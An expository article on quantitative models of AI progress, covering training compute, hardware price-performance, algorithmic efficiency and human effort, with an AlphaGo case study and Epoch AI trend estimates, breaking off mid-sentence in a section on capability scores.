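# Modelling AI progress: how hardware, algorithms and human effort combine

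## The quantities in a model of AI progress and how they connect

A model of AI progress is a set of explicit quantities and equations used to explain how fast AI systems have improved and project how fast they will improve. AI systems improve as computing hardware gets faster, companies buy more of it, and researchers find algorithms that get more out of each unit of computing. The research takes people, who need computers to test their ideas. A useful model has to include how much each of these factors contributes and how a change in one affects the others.

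Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, made an early call for such models in a workshop paper, *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). He had noticed that people who argued about mass unemployment or an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence) relied on assumptions about how AI advances but rarely explained them well enough for anyone to check. Benchmarks did not fill this gap because they measure what a system can do at one moment, not how the field got there. Brundage also cited forecasting research in which formal models generally beat intuition and quantitative forecasts generally beat qualitative ones. His paper contains no equations, but it names the parts a model would need and describes how they connect.

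### The parts

Hardware speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. Training compute, written T, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. T is the product of the chips' speed, the number of chips, the time they run and the fraction of their full speed they reach in practice. Using ten times as many chips can therefore raise T tenfold even if the chips don't improve. Hardware price-performance, which is separate from both, is the hardware speed available per dollar.

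An algorithm is the procedure that the hardware carries out. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use the word for everything from the code that defines a model's architecture to the methods for training it. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If A is 1 for last year's methods, and this year's methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, A is now 3.

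Capability, C, is how well a system performs on a stated index. The choice of index matters because a percentage score cannot exceed 100, while a chess-style rating has no upper limit.

Human input covers the researchers (L) who devise the algorithms and the labour of fitting a system to a particular task. Data has no variable of its own here, although Sastry and colleagues list it as a technical input alongside algorithms and compute. It usually enters through those two instead. More data takes more operations to process, which raises T, and better data can reduce the operations needed, which raises A.

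### Growth factors, logarithms and elasticities

Suppose training compute grows 4× in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. A model trained at the end of the year uses four times as many operations, and each operation does the work that three did before, so the combined gain is 4 × 3 = 12×. Because these growth factors multiply, adding them or their percentages gives the wrong answer. Growth of 300% and growth of 200% combine to make growth of 1,100%, not 500%.

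Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why almost every chart of AI progress has a logarithmic axis. In base 10, log 4 is 0.60 and log 3 is 0.48, and their sum is 1.08, which is log 12. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or an "order of magnitude", so the example gives slightly more than one order of magnitude a year. Because the logs add, we can also divide the growth into shares. Compute contributed 0.60 of the 1.08, or 56%, and algorithms contributed the other 44%. In base 2, the same sum gives the number of doublings, which is about 3.6 in the year, or one every 3.3 months.

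An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is

ε = d ln Y / d ln X,

and if ε is constant then Y is proportional to X raised to the power ε. For a large change, divide the logarithm of the output's growth factor by the logarithm of the input's. If four times the input yields twice the output, ε = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. An elasticity below 1 means that each further doubling of the input buys less than a doubling of the output. Nothing guarantees that ε stays the same along the way, and real data often show it falling.

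### Four links between hardware and software

Brundage soon had a chance to try his scheme on AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at the board game Go, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016, just before AlphaGo played the far stronger Lee Sedol, Brundage asked in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of the advance came from the algorithm.

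AlphaGo chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and favours the moves that tend to turn out well. DeepMind added two neural networks, a "policy network" that proposed promising moves and a "value network" that estimated who would win from a given position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated the program on many hardware configurations, using both CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (graphics chips that also suit neural networks). The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

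| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (strongest earlier program in the test) | 32 | none | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (largest tested) | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The tournaments behind these numbers had different time limits, so small gaps mean little. The table lists only the hardware used for playing. Training took about a month in total on 50 GPUs, and only training counts towards T.

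The table shows the first of the links in Brundage's 2015 paper, that faster hardware raises what a given algorithm achieves. On the relative contributions of hardware and algorithms, he could cite only Katja Grace's 2013 finding, from several domains, that algorithmic progress had added 50–100% as much as hardware. The ratings also give a rough elasticity. Going from one GPU to eight added 709 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 59, so the elasticity of the odds with respect to GPUs is log 59 / log 8, or roughly 2. Going from eight GPUs to 280, with CPUs rising about in step, added 278 points and multiplied the odds by about five. That gives an elasticity of about 0.45 for the machine as a whole, so returns to hardware had fallen steeply but were still positive.

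Brundage used the same data to forecast AlphaGo's strength against Lee Sedol. The ratings in the hardware test came from games with two seconds per move, but AlphaGo would have closer to five minutes per move against Lee. Extending the trend, he predicted a rating near 3,500, about Lee's own level, with no improvement to the algorithm. The elasticity of 0.45 gives a similar answer: 150 times the computing per move adds about 390 points to 3,168. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but this is only limited evidence for the forecast, because DeepMind had been improving the algorithm in the meantime and the result can't separate the effect of those improvements from that of more computing.

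Brundage's second link runs from software to hardware, because better software lets more hardware work in parallel. His examples were DistBelief and Gorila, two Google systems for spreading neural network training over large clusters. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network with DistBelief. For play, it wrote a distributed search in which one master machine kept the tree of moves and sent positions to other machines for evaluation. A program that cannot divide its work cannot benefit from a cluster of 280 GPUs. In the test, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs, the best hardware it supported.

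The third link is that hardware and software can also each make a system faster at the same level of skill. Brundage separated level from speed, a distinction borrowed from research on human intelligence. AlphaGo's value network shows how software can increase speed. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as playing out games with DeepMind's strongest policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation. In a timed game, however, a faster program also plays at a higher level because it can examine more positions before it must move, so a modeller who enters the gain as both speed and strength counts it twice.

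The last link is indirect. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. The first stage of training AlphaGo's policy network took around three weeks on 50 GPUs. At that pace, a team with one such cluster can try about 17 variants a year, or about 35 with chips twice as fast. These runs use experiment compute, E, which is distinct from the T of the final model. This link matters more for a long-run model than the other three because it is the one through which hardware changes the growth of A.

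### What people contribute

In Brundage's account, people invent the algorithms and also prepare a system to perform, by tuning it, choosing its features or adapting it to a task.

He proposed that a given performance represents more progress the less human input went into preparing the system. He called the relation inversely proportional but gave no units, so it is safer to read it as a ranking. His example was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari video games at a human level without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it what to look for on the screen. A system also represents more progress if a non-expert can apply it to a new problem than if it needs a graduate student. These comparisons hold only when other things are equal, because people sometimes add more input to reach a higher level of performance.

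People wrote some of the features in AlphaGo's search by hand, and its policy network first learned to imitate the moves in 160,000 games between strong human players on KGS, an online Go server. Brundage said that nobody could tell how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on those games until DeepMind trained a version without them.

In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules, started from random play and learned entirely from games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It played on 4 of Google's TPUs (chips built for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. The network design had also improved, so the score alone does not show that human games were dispensable. The team showed this by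 training a network of the same new design on records of human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

The first human role had therefore shrunk to almost nothing, but the second had not, since AlphaGo Zero's paper has seventeen authors. Brundage wanted to measure this second role by effort, for example in research years adjusted for quality, and he noted that studies of clean energy had used funding as a proxy. The original AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, while a rival effort at Facebook had one or two. Brundage thought a large group of experts working on one problem should be expected to make progress, so he rated the achievement slightly lower. People's contribution is also visible when the other inputs barely change. Sastry and colleagues mention the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models,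 whose inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

### Several states of the art

If performance depends on hardware, data and human help, a field can have several "states of the art". Brundage recommended using the plural and giving the conditions that produced each one. The best result on an ordinary consumer computer is one, and the best on the world's largest cluster is another. Which one matters depends on the purpose; the consumer-computer result, for example, is more relevant to whether small firms will automate a task.

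For AlphaGo, such an entry would list an Elo of 2,890 when playing on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, a month of training on 50 GPUs, 160,000 human games, and a team of 15 to 20. Brundage observed that comparing the 280-GPU version with Crazy Stone means comparing two different states of the art, one for a large team with a great deal of computing power and one for a small team with little. The 280-GPU version leads Crazy Stone by 1,239 Elo points, but with one GPU AlphaGo's lead falls to about 250, a little more than one amateur rank. He concluded that the gain on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the headline figure.

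One result in DeepMind's paper suggests that the networks mattered more than the hardware. Silver and colleagues removed both networks and ran the rest of the program on the same single machine, leaving the GPUs idle. The rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, a larger difference than the whole range of hardware in the table produced. But the stripped-down program is a poor substitute for the earlier state of the art, because it was weaker than Crazy Stone and its simulated games used less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the best rival programs. The fairest reading is that the new algorithm's advantage depended on the hardware, and was modest with one GPU but very large with eight.

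### The simplest model

Most work on AI progress starts from a model that keeps only two of these quantities:

C = f(A × T).

Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. The function f converts it into a score on the chosen index. The only assumption about f is that more effective compute gives a higher score. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and A = 1, and a year later trains another with T = 4 × 10²⁵ and A = 3. Effective compute is then 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the new model should score as well as one trained by the old method with twelve times the original compute. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of T. A forecaster can therefore measure the two separately and add them.

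This is convenient, but it rests on three assumptions that need testing. One is that the gains multiply, meaning that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at any size of training run. The benefit of AlphaGo's networks varied with scale, at least for the hardware used in play. If training works the same way, A has a different value at each scale.

The simple model also assumes that A grows at a fixed rate, such as 3× a year, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Brundage's fourth link and his second human role both contradict this, because algorithms come from researchers who run experiments. If the supply of chips stalled and T stopped growing, the simple model would still predict 3× annual growth from algorithms, whereas a model in which discoveries need ever larger experiments would predict that this growth slows too.

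The remaining assumption is that people are the only researchers. Brundage made this assumption in 2015, qualifying it with "for the foreseeable future, at least". Once AI systems do part of the research, capability becomes an input to the growth of A as well as a result of it. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much extra research a gain in capability makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

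## Measuring growth in hardware and compute

The simple model represents growth in training compute, T, as a single number, such as 4× a year. To judge whether that rate will last, a modeller has to break T into its factors, because they grow for different reasons and some have upper limits.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

For one training run,

T = N × s × u × t,

for N chips with a peak speed of s operations per second each, running for t seconds at utilisation u (the share of peak speed achieved). Utilisation stays below 1 because chips spend part of the run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Then T = 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

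Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems, fitted separate exponential trends to three of these factors for the leading models since 2018.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural log of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 |
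| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | 1.43 |

The three logs add up to 1.29, so extra chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs 33% and faster chips 26%. The three factors multiply to 3.65×, less than the 4.17× in the last row, because the database has chip counts for some models and run lengths for others. When Epoch AI kept only the models with data on all three factors, the product of the factors grew 4.27× a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate.

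Utilisation is missing from the table because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Among those, it rose about 1.1× a year (90% interval 1.0–1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth. It can't contribute for long, because at that rate it would rise from 40% to 100% in under ten years, and no real cluster reaches 100%.

Run length has a nearer limit. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3–1.5), and it expects them to reach about nine months around 2027 (2025–2029). Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later, with newer chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for these models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4–6×). If run length (t) stops growing, all else equal, compute growth falls to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6× a year. Developers could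 make up the difference with more chips, but the annual growth factor of N, the number of chips, would have to be 1.4 times as large as before.

The choice of models and start date also affects the rates. Using the top five models instead of the top ten raises the chips' share of growth from 40% to 48%, and starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4× to 1.6×. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went on simulating games to generate data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. For the longer record starting in 2010, Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a rate of 4–5× a year from a May 2024 Epoch AI study. The newer figure of 5× is close to that.

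### Price-performance and spending

A developer can also raise T by spending more or by getting more computing for each dollar. Let p be the price of a chip and τ its working life. A run that occupies N chips for a time t uses up N × p × t / τ dollars' worth of them, and the equation for T becomes

T = (N × p × t / τ) × (s / p) × (u × τ).

The first bracket is spending on the run, and the second is hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, so the same 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. If they last four years, a 90-day run uses about 6% of their life, or $18.5 million of hardware. Each dollar buys 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the total is again 3.1 × 10²⁵. Electricity, networking and staff would be extra costs.

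In this version, more chips and longer runs both count as spending. A faster chip counts as an improvement only if its speed has risen by a larger factor than its price. For example, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, in constant dollars, as the company's P100 did at its 2016 launch. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so its price-performance is about 37 times higher.

If training compute grows 4.5× a year and price-performance grows 1.3×, which was Epoch AI's earlier figure, then better hardware per dollar supplies 17% of the growth on a log scale (ln 1.3 / ln 4.5 = 0.26 / 1.50). The rest comes mainly from spending, which has to rise almost 3.5× a year.

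Epoch AI has since revised the price-performance figure upward, to 1.49× a year (90% interval 1.36–1.66) for chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. If training compute grows 5× a year, hardware's share of that growth is 25% (0.40 of 1.61 in natural logs). Pairing the bottom of one interval with the top of the other gives a range of 17% to 37%, so spending still accounts for most of the growth. Spending would have to grow 3.4× a year (5 / 1.49), which is close to the separate estimate of 3.5× for training costs reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. The series cover different periods, so some of that agreement may be luck.

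The 1.49× is an average over three uneven years. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A straight line between the first and last quarters, instead of a fit to all twelve, gives about 1.40×. The average also depends on how spending is divided among chips, because Epoch AI weights each chip by the dollars spent on it. It values Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, without the margin an outside customer would pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If buyers moved a tenth of their spending from H100s to that TPU, the average would rise by 49%, equal to a full year's progress, even if no chip improved. Inflation makes a smaller difference. In current dollars the growth rate is 1.45×, which is the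 appropriate rate for models whose spending figures are also in current dollars.

Hardware progress and compute growth need separate variables because they have different rates and causes. Hardware price-performance improves by 1.49× a year, which compounds to a factor of 7 over five years, while training compute grows by 5× a year, which compounds to a factor of 3,125. If AI companies froze their budgets, training compute would keep growing at roughly the lower rate, and a model with a single hardware variable can't represent that. Price-performance depends on research by chip makers, which has had diminishing returns, while spending depends on what investors expect to earn.

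### World computing capacity

The world's stock of AI chips limits the size of any one training run, and it is also used to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI at first estimated that the stock's computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7–4.1). In an October 2026 update, it estimated growth since 2024 at about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when the H100 set off a surge. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, enters the sales figures.

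Epoch AI fitted both rates to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. People often quote them as growth rates for total capacity, which can be quite different when sales growth is changing. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the total was 100 units at the end of 2024, companies added 200 units in 2025 and 74 in 2024. They therefore had 26 units at the end of 2023, and the total grew 3.8× during 2024. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they come to 500 units and the total rises from 300 to 800, or 2.7×. Growth in the total therefore slows after growth in sales does. The measured figure for the year to mid-2026 is similar, at 2.6×.

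Individual companies' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's rose around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. Excluding the effect of longer runs from the 5× annual growth in training compute, the speed of the leading training clusters has risen about 3.6× a year, so a single run has been taking a growing share of the world's chips. If cluster speed kept growing 3.6× a year and world capacity 2.6×, a run that used 1% of world capacity today would need all of it in about 15 years. A model of AI research should therefore use the world's capacity only if it covers the whole industry, and a single company's capacity if it covers that company's research.

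### Where hardware ends and software begins

All of these capacity figures use peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications. The total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, is based on each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. A modeller who treats peak speed as achieved speed when utilisation is 40% overstates T by a factor of 2.5. The growth rate is still correct if utilisation is steady, so the error mostly affects comparisons of level. A modeller can detect it by also estimating compute from model size and data, since training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If the estimate from chips and time is 2.5 times this second estimate, the modeller has probably left u out of the calculation.

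Lower-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in fewer bits, causes a different error, double counting. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers typically does twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If a developer finds a way to train in 8 bits without losing quality, the same cluster performs twice the operations in the same time, so T doubles. If the modeller also doubles A to account for 8-bit training, estimated effective compute quadruples, although actual effective compute has only doubled.

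Epoch AI's price-performance series avoids this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits. The chip above scores 16 × 10¹⁵ in either format, so a change of format alone adds nothing. But when developers move to fewer bits, raw operations per dollar rise faster than 1.49× a year, and the modeller has to include that gain somewhere else, and only once. The trend also depends on which format is measured. Heffernan reports a study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson in which the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic (1.62× a year) and every 1.67 years in 32-bit (1.51× a year).

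Memory and networks matter most when chips run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for "agentic inference", or running AI systems that carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6× in a year, while peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6×. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI modelled how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. That workload depends heavily on a chip's memory capacity and how fast it can move data. One GB300 handles eight times as much of it as an H200, an earlier Nvidia chip. Blackwell chips supply 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only 50% of its peak speed.

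Using peak speed to measure research inference compute, K, would therefore have understated a year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. But the 4.6× gain (90% interval 4.2–5.1) is a calculated figure, and when Epoch AI checked the calculation on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The gain may also be hard to repeat, since the same calculation gives only a 2.2× step from the GB300 to the Rubin generation. These figures don't apply directly to training, where slow memory and networks show up as low utilisation.

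Some software makes a run faster without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention is the usual example. In the attention step, a language model compares each token with the others, and ordinary programs write large intermediate tables to the chip's main memory and read them back. FlashAttention does the same calculation in small blocks that fit in faster memory on the chip. The number of operations hardly changes, but the chip spends less time waiting for data. If utilisation rises from 30% to 45%, a run with the same T finishes in two-thirds of the time, or the chip can perform 1.5 times as many operations in the original time.

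By the definition used here, that gain belongs to u and therefore to T, even though programmers made the improvement, because A counts only savings in operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also defines A in terms of training compute, but suggests measuring it by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. A measure in hours includes FlashAttention and anything else that keeps chips busy, so a modeller who multiplies it by a T that also reflects rising utilisation counts the 1.5× gain twice, as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

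### What the public record has lacked since 2024

Estimates of T have become much weaker as leading companies have stopped disclosing how they train their models. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 5× growth a year, the largest run should have reached roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. No public estimate confirms that it has, and the dashboard's 5× is best read as a trend fitted mostly to older models.

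Some evidence also suggests that the newest model is no longer always the largest. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. A trend line drawn through record-breaking runs would leave out GPT-5. The simple model can account for GPT-5 only through a rise in algorithmic efficiency, A. For example, if training compute, T, fell by half while effective compute tripled, A must have risen sixfold.

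For the closed models of 2026, capability is much better documented than compute. In September, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Neither model has a public estimate of T.

Company-wide figures are an imperfect substitute for data on training runs, because they also include compute used for customers and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) found for Epoch AI that final training runs take only a minority of what companies spend on research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, based on the company's disclosures of its electrical power. Compute spending shows a similar trend, growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, according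 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The unknown share greatly affects T. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI put a tenth of its end-of-2025 capacity into one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, T would be about 5 × 10²⁶. With half the capacity, it would be 2.6 × 10²⁷. This fivefold difference is as large as a year's growth in frontier training compute, and it causes an equally large difference in any estimate of A calculated by dividing effective compute by T.

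## Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency, A, directly, so they infer it from models' performance and training compute, T. Published estimates of its growth range from under 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it is because the methods measure different things.

### Subtracting the effect of hardware

The oldest method takes the total improvement in a field and subtracts what faster hardware explains. Katja Grace applied it in 2013 to chess, Go, physics simulations, SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes her method for the two board games. She estimated from the literature how many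 Elo points a doubling of hardware was worth, used Moore's law (the trend of chip density doubling about every two years) to work out how many points hardware explained, and credited software with the rest. Across all these fields, she found 50–100% as much progress from algorithms as from hardware, which is the figure Brundage cited.

The weak point is the assumed return to hardware. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds 60 points and hardware doubles five times in a decade, for a total of 300 points. If programs improved by 500 points, algorithms account for the other 200, or 67% as much as hardware. If each doubling adds only 40 points, hardware accounts for 200 and algorithms for 300, or 150% as much. AlphaGo's ratings showed how much this return can change with scale. Grace also called her figures optimistic, because problems with fast progress attract attention and problems with good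 measures probably improve faster than others.

For some programs, researchers can avoid the assumption by running old software on new machines and new software on old ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. SAT solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Over two decades, better software had therefore improved performance about as much as better hardware. A similar test of language models would require training a 2012 design with today's compute, which nobody has done at full scale.

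### Fixing a target and counting operations

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, held performance fixed instead. They used the score of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They retrained later designs from public code and found the point in training at which each one matched that score. They calculated the compute used up to that point by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes.

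By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes and each pass used half the operations. That is a gain of about 1.7× a year for seven years. Moore's law would have given 11× in total over the same period. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000× between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown applied the simple model, A × T, and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million×, which implies that algorithms contributed 25×, or 20% of the total on a log scale.

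Small choices about training affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning steps of later designs shrink more smoothly during training, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although final accuracy hardly changed.

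The choice of target can matter even more. An early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a demanding target, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimated that the measured pace differs by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets.

For language models, a comparable target is GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with the whole 700-fold fall in the time needed to match it, which is correct only if the hardware was the same. The hardware changed in a similar comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Nanochat, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week,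 while Karpathy used eight H100s for three hours.

Byrnes suggested that the 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Code that makes better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, Epoch AI's earlier figure of 1.3× a year for price-performance. Removing it leaves 100× over seven years, or 1.9× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the raw saving. Better use of the chips is part of T, so removing that factor as well leaves a 40× rise in A, or 1.7× a year.

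### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

Researchers can fit a curve to hundreds of models at once, without choosing a single performance target. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, faster than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found. Ho and colleagues then applied the method to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

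They started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to its size and its data. They then let both inputs become more effective over time:

loss = c + a / (P × e^(g_P × t))^α + b / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β.

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other values come from the fit. If g_P and g_D are zero, this is the ordinary scaling law. If they are positive, a model needs fewer parameters and tokens each year to reach the same loss. Training compute is about 6 × P × D, so the growth rate of A is g_P + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_P + g_D) years. With g_P = 0.4 and g_D = 0.6, for example, it halves every 0.69 years, or 8.3 months.

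Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models tested on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They had all the data needed to fit the equation for 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. They usually set c to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from the data. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

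A halving time of h months means that A grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. For 8.4 months, that is 2.7× a year, and the ends of the interval give 1.8× and 6.4×. Over three years, the compute-equivalent gain is 2^(36/8.4), or about 19.5, so a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations should match one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations using the methods of three years ago. The uncertainty compounds too, and the three-year interval runs from 5.7× to 256×.

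A compute-equivalent gain can also be converted into years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer had a gain of 7.2× over earlier designs (95% interval 3.3–45.7). At 2.7× a year, that equals log 7.2 / log 2.7, or about two years of ordinary progress.

Ho and colleagues' estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply that algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving of even 10,000×.

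The main difficulty is that algorithms and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The data are also thin. When Ho and colleagues left out all the Transformers, the central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval widened enough to include the possibility of no progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) adds that the method assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

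*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The equation lets algorithm quality vary only with the date, so it treats every company in a given year as having equally good algorithms. The paper shows that this biases the result if companies with better algorithms tend to use either more or less compute than others.

Estimates can miss algorithmic progress when companies with more compute also have better algorithms. Suppose performance rises one unit for every tenfold increase in A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is compute, and A grows 3.2× a year, which adds half a unit. In each of two years, a large company uses ten times the compute of a small one, and both use ten times more in the second year than in the first. Each company therefore improves by 1.5 units between the years. If the large company's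 algorithms are also 3.2× better, it leads by 1.5 units within each year. A fit that attributes this whole lead to compute overestimates the effect of a tenfold increase in compute as 1.5 units. The tenfold growth in compute between years then accounts for the whole improvement, so estimated algorithmic progress is zero.

Now suppose that the large company's algorithms are 3.2× worse. It leads by only 0.5 units, so tenfold compute seems to be worth 0.5. That leaves 1.0 unit of the yearly improvement for algorithms. Each unit now appears to need 100× more compute, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is 100× a year. Whitfill's own summary, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, also allows for error in both directions, although people often cite the argument as a reason to think progress has been overestimated.

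In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and accepted that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. He also reported that recalculating the 2024 estimate with updated data gives a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

### Using capability scores

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and most benchmarks of useful skills last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same method, with newer data and different units, for the ECI.

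Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The expected score is

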